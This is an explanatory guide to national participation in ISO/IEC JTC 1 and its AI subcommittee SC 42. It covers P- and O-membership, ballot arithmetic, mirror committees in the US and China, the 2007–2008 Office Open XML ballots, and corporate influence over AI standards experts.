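# How countries take part in ISO/IEC JTC 1: membership, national mirror committees, experts and liaison organizations

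## Joining JTC 1 and voting in it: participating and observing members

ISO/IEC JTC 1 is the committee in which countries agree on international standards for information technology. It is run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which both publish voluntary technical standards for companies and governments. Their members are national standards organizations, and each country can have one in ISO and one in the IEC. ISO has 173 members, according to the *GICS BBT EAP AI Workshop Agenda* from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the member for the United States. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers nearly everything else. Computing falls within both fields, so the two organizations share a committee to avoid writing competing standards.

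Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1) has published over 3,600 standards and has more than 500 in development, according to its *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Its standards include the MPEG-4 video format and ISO/IEC 27001, which organizations use to manage information security. The committee divides most of its work among 24 subcommittees, each with its own subject, chair and members.

Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) writes standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and advises other ISO and IEC committees whose standards involve AI, in fields such as health care and finance. JTC 1 decided to create it in 2017, at a plenary (a meeting of the full committee) in Vladivostok, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). ANSI provides the secretariat, and ISO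 lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

### The rulebook and the stages of a standard

*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedures for all these committees. It uses the term "national body" for a country's member organization because ISO and the IEC have different names for it. Until 2026 JTC 1 also worked under its own supplement. In a letter of 1 May, ISO (2026) told its members that a single edition would replace that supplement and the separate ISO and IEC ones from 5 October 2026. Guides to JTC 1 from before that date therefore describe superseded rules, such as a fast-track procedure and a separate JTC 1 route for outside specifications. A single adoption process has replaced both. As part of the same change, from May 2027 committees will review each published standard by a "stability date" that they set themselves.

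A standard goes through six stages. An optional preliminary stage can come first, for ideas that are not yet ripe.

| Stage | Document | What national bodies do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | P-members vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or as few as 8 |
| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Their experts write the text in a working group | Until the experts reach consensus |
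| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | P-members and O-members comment | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft (DIS in ISO) | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | Nothing further; central staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks |

The committee draft is the main occasion for national comments, but it does not normally go to a vote. The chair judges whether the P-members have reached consensus. The ISO/IEC Directives define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter. The chair can also skip the committee stage after consulting the project's leaders.

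The final draft ballot may not happen either. If an enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication, so a country that saves its objections for the last ballot may lose the chance to raise them. If there is a final ballot, national bodies can accept or reject the text but not amend it, and any comments they attach are held until the next review. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a project for an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

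### Choosing a status in each committee

Clause 1.7 of the Directives gives every national body the right to take part in every committee, but the body must tell the central office in what capacity it intends to take part in each one. A country therefore does not join JTC 1 automatically by belonging to ISO or the IEC.

A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every question formally put to a vote within the committee, on proposals for new work, on enquiry drafts and on drafts for final approval. It must also contribute to meetings. In return, P-members decide the committee's own business by vote. Most questions need a simple majority of the P-members voting, but some more important ones, such as setting up a subcommittee or approving its chair, need two-thirds of the parent committee's P-members voting. A country that wants to run a committee's secretariat must also commit to participating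 actively.

An observing member, or O-member, receives the committee's documents and may send comments and attend meetings, but has no duty to vote. The committee must respond to every comment it receives on a committee draft or an enquiry draft, including comments from O-members.

A country can also choose to be neither a participating nor an observing member. It gives up the committee's documents and meetings but can still vote on enquiry drafts and final drafts, because every national body may do so whatever its status in the committee that wrote them. For example, a country with no AI experts and no seat in SC 42 can still help decide whether an SC 42 draft becomes an International Standard.

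Countries join subcommittees separately from JTC 1. A P-member of JTC 1 does not become a member of SC 42, the AI subcommittee, unless it asks to, and a country can join SC 42 without joining JTC 1. Singapore is a participating member of JTC 1 and only eight of its subcommittees, including those for information security, cloud computing and AI, according to *Participation in international standardisation*, a list from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) that puts observing memberships under a separate heading. In September 2025, SC 42 had 49 P-members and JTC 1 had 47, so at least two countries were participating fully in AI standards work without being P-members of JTC 1.

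Under clause 1.3.1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, each country has one vote in a joint committee, including those that have different organizations in ISO and the IEC. If both organizations want to take part, the country sends a single delegation, and one organization takes administrative responsibility. That organization circulates the documents at home, submits the comments and casts the vote.

A national body can join, leave or change status at any time, even shortly before an important ballot. Several did so in 2007 before the vote on Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format. The only restriction is on countries that have lost P-status for neglecting their duties.

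### How a P-member loses its status

Clause 1.7.4 contains two tests, and failing either one starts the procedure.

A P-member is considered inactive only if it has missed two successive committee meetings, attending neither in person nor online, and has no expert appointed to the technical work. Under this rule, a country that never sends anyone to a plenary is still considered active as long as one of its experts is listed in a working group.

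A P-member fails the voting test if it has "failed to vote on any of the following", where the list covers ballots at the proposal, enquiry and approval stages. This most naturally means that one missed ballot is enough, although it could be read more leniently. Abstaining counts as taking part, and ISO and the IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack a national consensus or expert input, so a P-member could meet its duty to vote for years without voting yes or no.

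From there the steps are as follows.

1. The committee's secretariat notifies the central office of ISO or the IEC.
2. The chief executive reminds the national body of its obligation to take an active part.
3. If no satisfactory response arrives within four weeks, the national body automatically becomes an O-member.
4. A national body that does respond, but remains inactive by the test of meetings and experts, has until the end of the next plenary, or at least six months. Then it too becomes an O-member.
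5. After 12 months as an O-member, the national body may ask for its P-membership back, and the central office must grant it.

The committee does not vote on the demotion, so the other members cannot use the procedure to push out a country that has kept up its duties, or protect one that has not. The penalty is also limited. The demoted country still votes on enquiry drafts and final drafts, but for the year it loses its vote on new projects and on the committee's internal decisions, and its vote on standards carries less weight.

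### Counting the votes on a draft

That difference in weight comes from a double test. Under clauses 2.6.3 and 2.7.3 of the ISO/IEC Directives, an enquiry draft or a final draft passes only if it meets both of these conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and other countries together, are negative.

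Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count in either condition. A country may not make a yes vote conditional on changes to the draft. If it finds the draft unacceptable as it stands, it has to vote no and explain what is technically wrong with the text.

To compare the two conditions, let P-members cast *a* votes in favour and *b* against, and let other countries cast *c* in favour and *d* against. The draft passes if *a* ≥ 2*b* and *a* + *c* ≥ 3(*b* + *d*). When only P-members vote, *c* and *d* are zero and the second condition becomes *a* ≥ 3*b*, which is stricter than the first. The draft then needs 75% support, and the better-known two-thirds threshold does not affect the result.

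Suppose P-members vote 21 to 9 in favour of a draft. Their 70% support satisfies the first condition, but the draft fails because 9 of the 30 votes, or 30%, are negative. If six countries that are not P-members also vote in favour, 9 of 36 votes are negative, which is exactly 25%, and the draft passes. It would also pass without those six votes if two of the nine objectors abstained or sent in no technical comments, since 7 negative votes out of 28 are also 25%.

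Outside votes can also defeat a draft. In a second invented ballot, P-members vote 24 to 6 in favour, so 20% of the votes are negative and the draft would pass on these votes alone. If three other countries vote no, 9 of the 33 votes are negative (27%) and it fails. Blocking a draft takes fewer outside votes than rescuing one, because it takes three extra votes in favour to offset each extra vote against.

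Votes from other countries cannot save a draft that lacks two-thirds support among the P-members. Suppose P-members vote 19 to 11, or 63% in favour, and 14 other countries all vote yes. The negative share is 11 of 44, exactly a quarter, which is within the limit, but the draft fails because P-member support is below two-thirds. If three of those 14 countries had been P-members, the P-member vote would have been 22 to 11, exactly two-thirds, and the same 44 votes would have approved the draft. The result of a close ballot can therefore depend on which countries became P-members beforehand.

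If an enquiry draft fails, the chair can put a revised version to another eight-week vote or send the text back to the committee stage, after consulting the project's leaders and the central office. The chair can also circulate a revised text as a draft Technical Specification, which changes who can vote. Cancelling the project requires a committee decision.

A Technical Specification can contain requirements, as a standard can. A committee may choose one when its subject is still under development, as much of AI is. Only P-members' votes decide whether to publish it. The ballot lasts eight weeks and requires approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, but the one-quarter limit on negative votes does not apply. Both invented drafts would pass as Technical Specifications, by 21 to 9 and 24 to 6. The committee could therefore resubmit the draft that failed by 21 to 9 as a Technical Specification,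 and it would pass if the P-members voted the same way again.

Technical Reports and Publicly Available Specifications need only a simple majority of the P-members voting. A Technical Report gives information and contains no requirements. A committee may publish a Publicly Available Specification to meet an urgent market need.

The work programme in the ISO/IEC JTC 1 plan for SC 42 includes several Technical Specifications on AI, among them a series on functional safety (keeping AI systems from causing harm through malfunction) and others on the efficiency of model training and on lightweight models. A country must be a P-member of SC 42 to vote on these, because its general right to vote on standards does not cover Technical Specifications.

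### How many countries take part

In September 2025, JTC 1 had 47 P-members and 58 O-members, according to the ISO/IEC JTC 1 business plan, and more than 4,500 experts were taking part in its work. The P-members and O-members combined are far fewer than ISO's total membership.

SC 42 grew from 31 P-members and 16 O-members in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page, to 49 P-members and 26 O-members by September 2025. By then it had more than 800 experts, and over a third of its national bodies were from developing countries.

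Fewer countries come to the meetings. The organizers expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at the SC 42 plenary of April 2026, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 P-members and one O-member, Peru, for the JTC 1 plenary in São Paulo in May 2026. P-member turnout was similar at earlier plenaries, with 27 listed for Chengdu in November 2025 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) and 28 for Darwin in May 2024 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). O-members attend irregularly. Six were listed for the Singapore plenary of May 2025, including Ethiopia, Libya and Rwanda (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

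The same P-members tend to attend each plenary. Of those listed for Chengdu and São Paulo, 21 were at both meetings and ten at only one. If the P-membership was still 47, about 16 countries missed two plenaries in a row. Under the current rules, a country that did so would lose its P-member status only if it also had no experts at work. These countries may well have voted on drafts regularly, since national bodies do that by correspondence. But they could not vote on the plenaries' own resolutions, because the Directives do not permit proxy votes. A resolution normally needs a simple majority of the P-members voting. With all 25 voting in São Paulo, 13 could have passed a resolution, little more than a quarter of the P-membership.

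## National mirror committees: how a country forms its position

Before a national body votes on a draft, a mirror committee in that country reads the text and agrees on the national position. A mirror committee is a domestic group that follows one international committee, comments on its drafts and nominates experts. The United States, for example, has one mirror committee for AI and another for cloud computing.

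### What the Directives require

Clause 1.7.1 of the ISO/IEC Directives makes each national body responsible for organizing its input on time and for taking account of all relevant interests in its country. The introduction to the Directives adds that a country should make its technical standpoint clear well before the final ballot. It also discourages delegations from raising substantial new comments at meetings, because the other delegations cannot consult at home before responding. National bodies are advised to abstain if they have no national consensus, but this advice is not binding.

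While a draft is out for ballot, the international committee may not formally discuss it at official meetings, and members may not circulate their positions through the ISO and IEC document systems. Formal debate on the text during an enquiry vote therefore has to take place in the national mirror committees.

The clause does not define what counts as a relevant interest. It also leaves each country to decide who may join a mirror committee, what membership costs, and what majority is needed for the country to vote yes or no. The voting rules do not require a national body to explain how it reached its decision.

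### The United States: ANSI, INCITS and the AI committee

ANSI holds the American vote, but other organizations run the mirror committees, which Americans call Technical Advisory Groups (US TAGs). The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) runs them for most of JTC 1. ANSI charges these organizations $575 for each ISO or JTC 1 committee in which they administer a US P-membership.

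INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups* lists the US Technical Advisory Groups (TAGs) for JTC 1 and its subcommittees. INCITS/Artificial Intelligence is the TAG for SC 42 and its working groups, while the INCITS Executive Board is the TAG for JTC 1 itself. The AI committee therefore decides the US vote on an AI draft, but the Executive Board decides the US vote on SC 42's next chair, because that is a JTC 1 decision. Three JTC 1 subcommittees, including the one for user interfaces, have no US TAG.

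An SC 42 enquiry draft passes through the American system in four steps.

1. The draft reaches INCITS/Artificial Intelligence from the central office through ANSI.
2. The committee's members study the text and propose comments. In a call for new members from about 2020, INCITS described monthly online meetings and standing groups for technical discussion.
3. The members vote on the US position. Foreign organizations may join the discussion, but only "U.S. National Interested Parties" may vote.
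4. ANSI submits the vote and comments as the national body.

ANSI also helps decide what to do with the comments, because it is the secretariat of SC 42. The Directives require it to act in an international capacity in that role and put aside any national position.

Under the INCITS (2021) rules, any organization that a technical committee's work directly and materially affects can be a voting member if it pays an annual service fee and attends meetings. A newcomer can't vote at its first meeting, but gains a vote by signing the membership agreement, paying the fee and attending one of the next two meetings. An organization that wants access without a vote can pay to become an advisory member.

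The term "National Interested Party" covers both organizations domiciled in the United States and the registered US branch offices of foreign companies, according to INCITS's *Digital Product Passport (DPP)*, a page about another of its committees. A European or Asian company with such a branch can therefore help decide the American vote.

Each company has one vote, whatever its size, and so does each university. Separate government agencies also have one each, but the Department of Defense may have up to four through its branches. Consultants must declare that no organization with its own vote is paying for their participation. An INCITS clause counts companies under common control as one member on the Executive Board, but it does not extend this rule to technical committees.

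The Executive Board appoints the chair of the AI committee, whose members can state a preference in a confidential 14-day ballot. The board itself must seek a balance between producers, users, government and other interests.

Each US TAG administrator has its own voting procedures. AAMI, which runs US TAGs for medical technology, requires a two-thirds vote, excluding abstentions, to approve a US position on a draft, but this rule does not apply to INCITS. The INCITS rules described here date from July 2021, and INCITS took comments on a draft revision until 2 January 2026.

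### China: SAC/TC28/SC42

China's mirror committee for SC 42 is SAC/TC28/SC42. SAC is the national body, TC28 is its information technology committee, and SC42 is the AI subcommittee, which has the same number as the international one. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a separate AI standards committee in 2024.

The Chinese committee's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). In July 2025 the committee had 62 individual expert members and 602 company members, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the European standards organizations finance the SESEC project to follow Chinese standardization for them. The Chinese committee had 27 working groups, 12 of them created in 2024, mostly for AI in particular industries. It held nearly 50 meetings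 that year.

Only part of this work concerns SC 42. One working group handles the international work. It has adopted the SC 42 standards on AI terminology and management systems for use in China and prepares Chinese proposals. Most of the other groups write Chinese standards on subjects such as large models, chips and robots. INCITS/Artificial Intelligence also works on both national and international standards, but the Chinese committee's domestic programme has government targets.

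The main guiding document is a set of guidelines the industry ministry issued in 2024, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The guidelines call for at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and for Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. A separate coordinating group decides which organizations are responsible for which national AI standards. When the State Council, China's cabinet, made trustworthy AI a task in its "AI+" plan of August 2025, the committee developed standards to support that task. SESEC concludes that China treats AI standardization as "a core instrument of national industrial and technology policy".

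The policy does not mean that China follows SC 42 at home. A country can lead an SC 42 project, vote for the resulting standard and still use a different one. China leads an SC 42 project on the risks of generative AI, and staff of the technology company Alibaba Cloud contribute to it. In December 2025 they were also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on the same subject. They had borrowed the international framework but expected to change so much of the technical content that the result would not count as an adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the Chinese standard before the international text was finished.

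Foreign companies can take part in the domestic work, but few seem to. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts of China's 2025 standard on large models.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror committee for SC 42 | INCITS/Artificial Intelligence | SAC/TC28/SC42 |
| Run by | INCITS | CESI |
| Members | Organizations, including companies, agencies and universities | 62 individual experts and 602 companies in July 2025 |
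| Admission | Annual fee; a vote only after attending meetings | The committee recruits members, about 58 companies a year |
| Who decides the vote | US National Interested Parties, one vote each | SAC casts the vote; SESEC describes no internal ballot |
| Information on members | INCITS names the committee's officers and their employers | SESEC gives totals |

INCITS lists the officers on the committee's web page, *AI*. The Chinese committee's size gives it many reviewers but no extra votes.

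### The Office Open XML ballots

A dispute over a document format in 2007 and 2008 showed how much can depend on national rules. Microsoft had submitted its Office Open XML format to Ecma International, an industry consortium. Ecma approved a specification of about 6,000 pages in December 2006 and sent it to JTC 1 under the fast-track procedure of the time. IBM, Sun Microsystems and free-software groups opposed it because ISO already had a standard for office documents, OpenDocument, and they saw no need for a second.

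The draft failed in the first ballot, which closed in September 2007 soon after several countries had become P-members.

| September 2007 | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Other countries | 34 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 51 | 18 | 18 |

The draft failed both conditions for approval, the first narrowly and the second by a wide margin. Negative votes were 26% of the total. If one country had abstained instead of voting no, the share would have been exactly 25%, which would have met the first condition. The second condition required two-thirds of the P-members voting to be in favour, but only 53% were. The countries outside the P-membership supported the draft by 34 to 3. If 13 of those 34 had also become P-members, the P-member vote would have been 30 to 15, exactly two-thirds.

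The fiercest arguments took place inside the countries. Many of the accounts come from people on one side of the dispute.

| Country | Vote in September 2007 | What happened at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | None counted | The national body annulled a vote that was 80% in favour, because one company had voted more than once |
| Norway | No | The committee grew from six or seven members to 30; in 2008 the national body's administration changed the vote to yes against the majority of the committee |
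| Germany | Yes, with comments | Two opponents, one of them Deutsche Telekom, reportedly could not vote because they had tried to join too late |
| Netherlands | Abstained | The committee's chair complained that Microsoft had blocked an almost unanimous conditional yes |
| Poland | Yes, with comments | One committee rejected the draft; the national body invalidated that vote and gave the decision to another committee, which approved it |
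| Switzerland | Yes, with comments | Critics complained of companies packing the committee, which its rules allowed; a repeat vote had the same result |
| United Kingdom | No | The national body later decided to vote yes, and the High Court rejected a user group's complaint about its procedure |
| United States | Yes, with comments | Sun voted against the draft in an INCITS committee but said it supported the aim of making the format a standard |

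The Swedish case is the best known. A Microsoft employee sent a memo asking two partner companies to join the Swedish committee and vote yes, and offered "marketing contributions" in return. Microsoft itself reported the memo to the Swedish national body. Jason Matusow, a director in its standards team, said that the employee had acted outside company policy and that Microsoft withdrew the memo as soon as it found out. The formal reason for annulling Sweden's vote was double voting, not the memo. The annulment did not change the international result, since one more yes would have left the negative share at 18 of 70, still above a quarter.

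In an open letter in February 2007, Microsoft in turn accused IBM of leading a worldwide campaign to persuade national bodies not even to consider the format. Both sides were lobbying the mirror committees. In Norway, every member who had joined the committee before the dispute argued for a no vote, so any support for the draft there came from newcomers.

After the first ballot, Ecma had to answer 1,027 comments. National delegations met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider 873 proposed changes, but had time to discuss only about a fifth of them. They decided the rest using a voting form. Countries then had 30 days to change their original votes. The Czech Republic, Norway and the United Kingdom changed from no to yes. India kept its no vote, and Belgium still abstained because its national body could not reach a consensus.

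This time 75% of the votes cast by P-members were in favour, and 14% of all votes were negative. ISO and IEC announced the approval on 2 April 2008. Among P-members there were three yes votes for every no, and the rule required only two. The draft would still have passed without the new P-members unless they supplied more than a third of the P-members' yes votes. Each country that switched from no to yes both added a vote in favour and removed one against.

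South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and IEC advised their management boards not to take the appeals further. ISO's secretary-general replied that the project had followed the JTC 1 rules and that the national bodies had voted "under their own responsibility". The appeals did not win enough support on the boards, and the standard was published in November 2008. Thirteen of the 23 members of the Norwegian committee had resigned the month before. Germany's national body, which had voted yes, found no serious breach of the rules but concluded that the fast-track procedure needed amending.

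### Could it happen again?

The current Directives would make the same route to approval much harder. An outside specification now needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting before its adoption can go to an enquiry ballot. If countries had voted at that first stage as they did in September 2007, Office Open XML would have stopped there, with 53%. Some countries might have voted to consider the text and rejected it later, but an adoption attempt now also ends if the enquiry ballot fails, so the Geneva meeting and the 30 days for changing votes could not have led to approval. The specification could have continued only as an ordinary project, with a new ballot on any revised enquiry draft, and only if its owner had accepted that option at the start.

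However, countries would have less time to read the text. The 2007 ballot lasted five months, while the ballot now lasts 12 weeks, plus four for the preliminary ballot.

Most of the national problems could still occur. Countries can still become P-members just before a vote. Each country still decides who may join its mirror committee, so what happened in Norway could happen wherever national rules allow it. Clause 1.7.1 would not clearly forbid an administration from overruling its committee, because it requires the national body to take account of the relevant interests but does not require a majority of them to prevail.

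Some countries have protections of their own. After 2007, Sweden changed its rules so that a member must take part in the work before it can vote. The American attendance rule is similar, but it would not stop a well-prepared campaign. If the AI committee still meets monthly, a company that attends its first meeting when a 12-week ballot opens could vote about a month later, several weeks before the ballot closes. The rule on consultants would have covered the offer in Sweden only if the partner companies were consultants.

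Countries that object to a decision can still appeal. The chief executive must refer an appeal against a JTC 1 decision to the technical management board within four weeks. The board must consider it at its next meeting and invite both sides to present their arguments online. A P-member can appeal about a draft only if a question of principle is involved or the contents could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. The board can reject the appeal, and work on the draft continues through the final ballot while the appeal is pending.

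## Who writes AI standards: working groups and company experts

A working group of individual experts writes each enquiry draft before mirror committees vote on it. Most of these experts are appointed by a national body but employed by someone else, often a company that makes or uses AI.

### From proposal to enquiry draft

The proposer of a new standard can be a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, an outside organization in category A liaison, or the leadership of ISO or the IEC. Proposers get the first chance to shape the text, because clause 2.3.4 of the ISO/IEC Directives requires them to make every effort to supply a working draft, or at least an outline. They also nominate the project leader, who manages the work until publication, and suggest which working group should take it.

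The P-members then vote, and the project starts only if both of these conditions hold:

- at least two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it;
- at least five P-members that voted yes nominate experts to work on it (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members).

Five is about a tenth of SC 42's 49 P-members. A committee may set a higher minimum. If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the proposer can ask for another four-week ballot to find more. The second condition sets a minimum number of countries but doesn't restrict who employs their experts, so five national bodies could meet it by nominating employees of the same multinational.

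The project leader and the nominated experts write the working draft. Countries that nominated no experts at the start can add them later. The project leader normally runs the discussion and reports to the convenor, who chairs the working group and has to bring its members to a consensus. The committee can appoint a project editor to maintain the text, and the editor must follow the group's instructions. The experts cannot widen the project's scope on their own, because that requires a two-thirds vote of the P-members.

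Experts may use AI tools in this work. ISO and the IEC updated their guidance on this in June 2026, according to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026). The guidance covers both individual tools and tools that national members or ISO and the IEC license, and it explains what experts and officers are responsible for when they use them.

Once the experts agree, the secretariat circulates their text as a committee draft. The comments usually go back to the same working group. After consulting the chair and the project leader, the secretariat proposes discussing the comments at a meeting, circulating a revised draft or moving on to the enquiry. If it proposes skipping the meeting, two P-members that disagree can insist on holding it. The text stays with the experts throughout, but the committee's chair decides when it is ready for the enquiry ballot.

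### Consensus and sustained opposition

The Directives define consensus as allowing some disagreement but no "sustained opposition" on substantial issues. Under clause 2.5.7, a view counts as sustained opposition if someone expresses it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with the committee's consensus. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned and whether the objectors are an important part of them.

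Suppose consumer organizations object at every meeting to how a draft defines acceptable risk. If the leadership considers consumers an important part of the interests concerned, it must try in good faith to settle the objection. It does not have to succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the leadership does not consider them an important part, it records the objection and the work continues. In both cases the draft can reach the enquiry ballot with the objection unresolved.

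Sustained opposition does not apply to that ballot, where only the countries' votes matter. Opponents can stop the draft at that stage by winning more than a quarter of the votes. The consumer organizations have no vote, so they would have to persuade mirror committees in enough countries to oppose it, though they could also appeal.

### The personal-capacity rule

Under clause 1.12.1, an expert from a P-member or a category A liaison acts in a personal capacity and does not officially represent the body that appointed them. A British expert can therefore argue for a text that BSI later votes against. The Directives recommend that experts stay in close contact with their national body and tell it what opinions they hear in the group. Convenors, project leaders and project editors have a stricter duty to put aside any national position.

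These rules deal with loyalty to a country. Clause 1.12 does not require experts to put aside their employer's interests, or to disclose their employer or clients. A committee may limit how many experts each P-member sends, but a company with staff in several countries can still have several people in the same working group.

Taking part also costs money. Experts in the European AI committee typically pay for their own travel and hotels, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. A large company can easily cover these costs for the three years a project may last, but a small charity or an independent academic may not be able to.

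### China's experts and the generative AI project

Corporate Europe Observatory found no recent figures on the affiliations of ISO and IEC experts. Most of the evidence for SC 42, which has more than 800 experts, comes from national lists and reports.

According to SESEC, China had over 100 experts registered in SC 42 in December 2025. That is very roughly one in eight of the total. They took part in all five working groups, six joint working groups (which SC 42 shares with other committees) and two ad hoc groups. They had led six published documents and were leading five more. Only two of the six are International Standards, one on data quality and one on knowledge engineering. The others are two Technical Specifications and two Technical Reports, which are easier to get through a vote.

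SESEC does not break the 100 down by employer, but companies are prominent in the Chinese effort. Huawei reported on progress in SC 42 at a symposium in Beijing in April 2026, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). Officials from the industry ministry, the commerce ministry and the market regulator attended. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* lists the 114 people on the Chinese AI committee's parent committee, which covers all of information technology. About half work for companies, many of them state-owned. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary each have a member. Another 13 come from military bodies, and the chair is from the industry ministry.

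Alibaba Cloud staff took part in the Chinese-led project to develop ISO/IEC TS 25568, a planned Technical Specification on addressing risks in generative AI systems, while also drafting a Chinese standard on the same subject. Unless SC 42 obtained an exception, the project needed experts from at least five countries to start, so the Chinese experts had to share the drafting.

These employees act in a personal capacity in the SC 42 working group, but they also draft for a national committee at home. Clause 1.12 does not forbid this double role, and the work may well benefit from people who know both texts. But the double role lets one company influence both the international guidance and the Chinese rules that depart from it. Alibaba Cloud's influence is hard to judge because SESEC does not report how many of the company's employees took part or which passages they wrote.

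### The American and Indian lists

The American mirror committee publishes the names of its member organizations. An April 2024 copy of INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists 42. They fall into these groups, judging mostly by their names.

| Kind of participant | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 18 | Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Businesses in other industries | 6 | John Deere, Lockheed Martin, Visa |
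| Consultancies, small firms and individuals | 6 | Accenture, Farance |
| Government agencies | 5 | Food and Drug Administration, National Security Agency |
| Standards, testing, research and trade bodies | 4 | ANSI, Underwriters Laboratories |
| Universities | 2 | George Mason, San Jose State |
| Non-profits concerned with AI risk | 1 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |

The first two groups make up 24 of the 42, or 57%. The list is probably incomplete, because Google is not on it although a Google employee was the committee's vice chair in May 2024, according to INCITS. The other officers at that time came from CertientAI, Accenture and Microsoft. CertientAI's chief executive was still the chair in June 2026, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Membership of the mirror committee also does not show which organizations have experts in SC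 42's working groups.

The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes a *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*. The October 2024 version names India's experts in each group and gives an employer for most of them. The employers include the software companies Infosys and TCS, the Indian arms of Intel, Samsung and ABB, several public technical institutes, and the bureau itself. Of the five people the list describes as project editors, three worked for companies (Intel India, ABB India and Infosys) and one for the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur.

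The list also shows that a registered expert may not be active. The bureau had asked its experts to confirm that they were contributing. It marked 33 of 86 registrations (38%) as "no further response" and proposed to remove them unless the expert replied and began to contribute. The share of experts who did not respond at all was lower, because some had registered in several groups and answered for only one or two. In the group on data, six of the ten registrations were marked this way. An earlier version from the Bureau of Indian Standards showed only one Indian expert in the joint group on functional safety, and that expert had not responded.

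An inactive expert still helps a country keep its P-membership. Convenors should report persistently inactive experts, and if the national body gives no satisfactory answer, the central office removes them. The national body cannot reappoint them to the same group for a year. India's standards bureau was checking for inactive experts itself. National totals, such as China's 100 experts, could include inactive ones.

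### Who holds the offices

Both the secretariat and the chair of SC 42 come from the American national body, ANSI. The convenors come from a wider range of countries. The table uses a list that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) published in November 2024, with one change because SESEC reported in December 2025 that China had replaced the United States as convenor of the group on data.

| Group | National body of SC 42's convenor |
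|---|---|
| WG 1, foundational standards | SCC (Canada) |
| WG 2, data | SAC (China) |
| WG 3, trustworthiness | NSAI (Ireland) |
| WG 4, use cases and applications | JISC (Japan) |
| WG 5, computational approaches | SAC (China) |
| JWG 2, testing | BSI (United Kingdom) |
| JWG 3, health informatics | JISC (Japan) |
| JWG 4, functional safety | UNI (Italy) |
| JWG 5, natural language processing | AFNOR (France) |
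| JWG 6, conformity assessment | SNV (Switzerland) |

The committee appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. Project editors come from a different mix of countries. When SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 projects in October 2020, four of the posts went to British editors, two each to German and French editors, one each to editors from China, India and Japan, and none to Americans.

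Readers can learn little about a person's employer from the name of their national body. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that the chair, Wael Diab, was a vice president in Huawei's research and development arm. It also found that the convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft.

### Do companies dominate?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies dominate AI standards and use their position to keep the requirements weak. Its main evidence concerns JTC 21 rather than SC 42. JTC 21 is a European committee that the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, and it writes standards to support the European Union's AI Act. It draws on some SC 42 standards, and some experts work in both committees.

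The group found 143 people involved in JTC 21, mostly by searching LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society organizations. Corporate and consultancy employees together made up 55%. The count leaves out people who do not mention the work online. The European Commission had put the total at more than 200.

The European Commission later cited questionnaire results that seem to contradict this in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to the questionnaire, which a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate and said it had no official data on affiliations.

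Both figures could be right. Corporations alone account for 38% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found, and it reaches a majority by adding consultancies. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, much of the disagreement would be about whom consultants speak for, and consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this lack of openness in July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but she called for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

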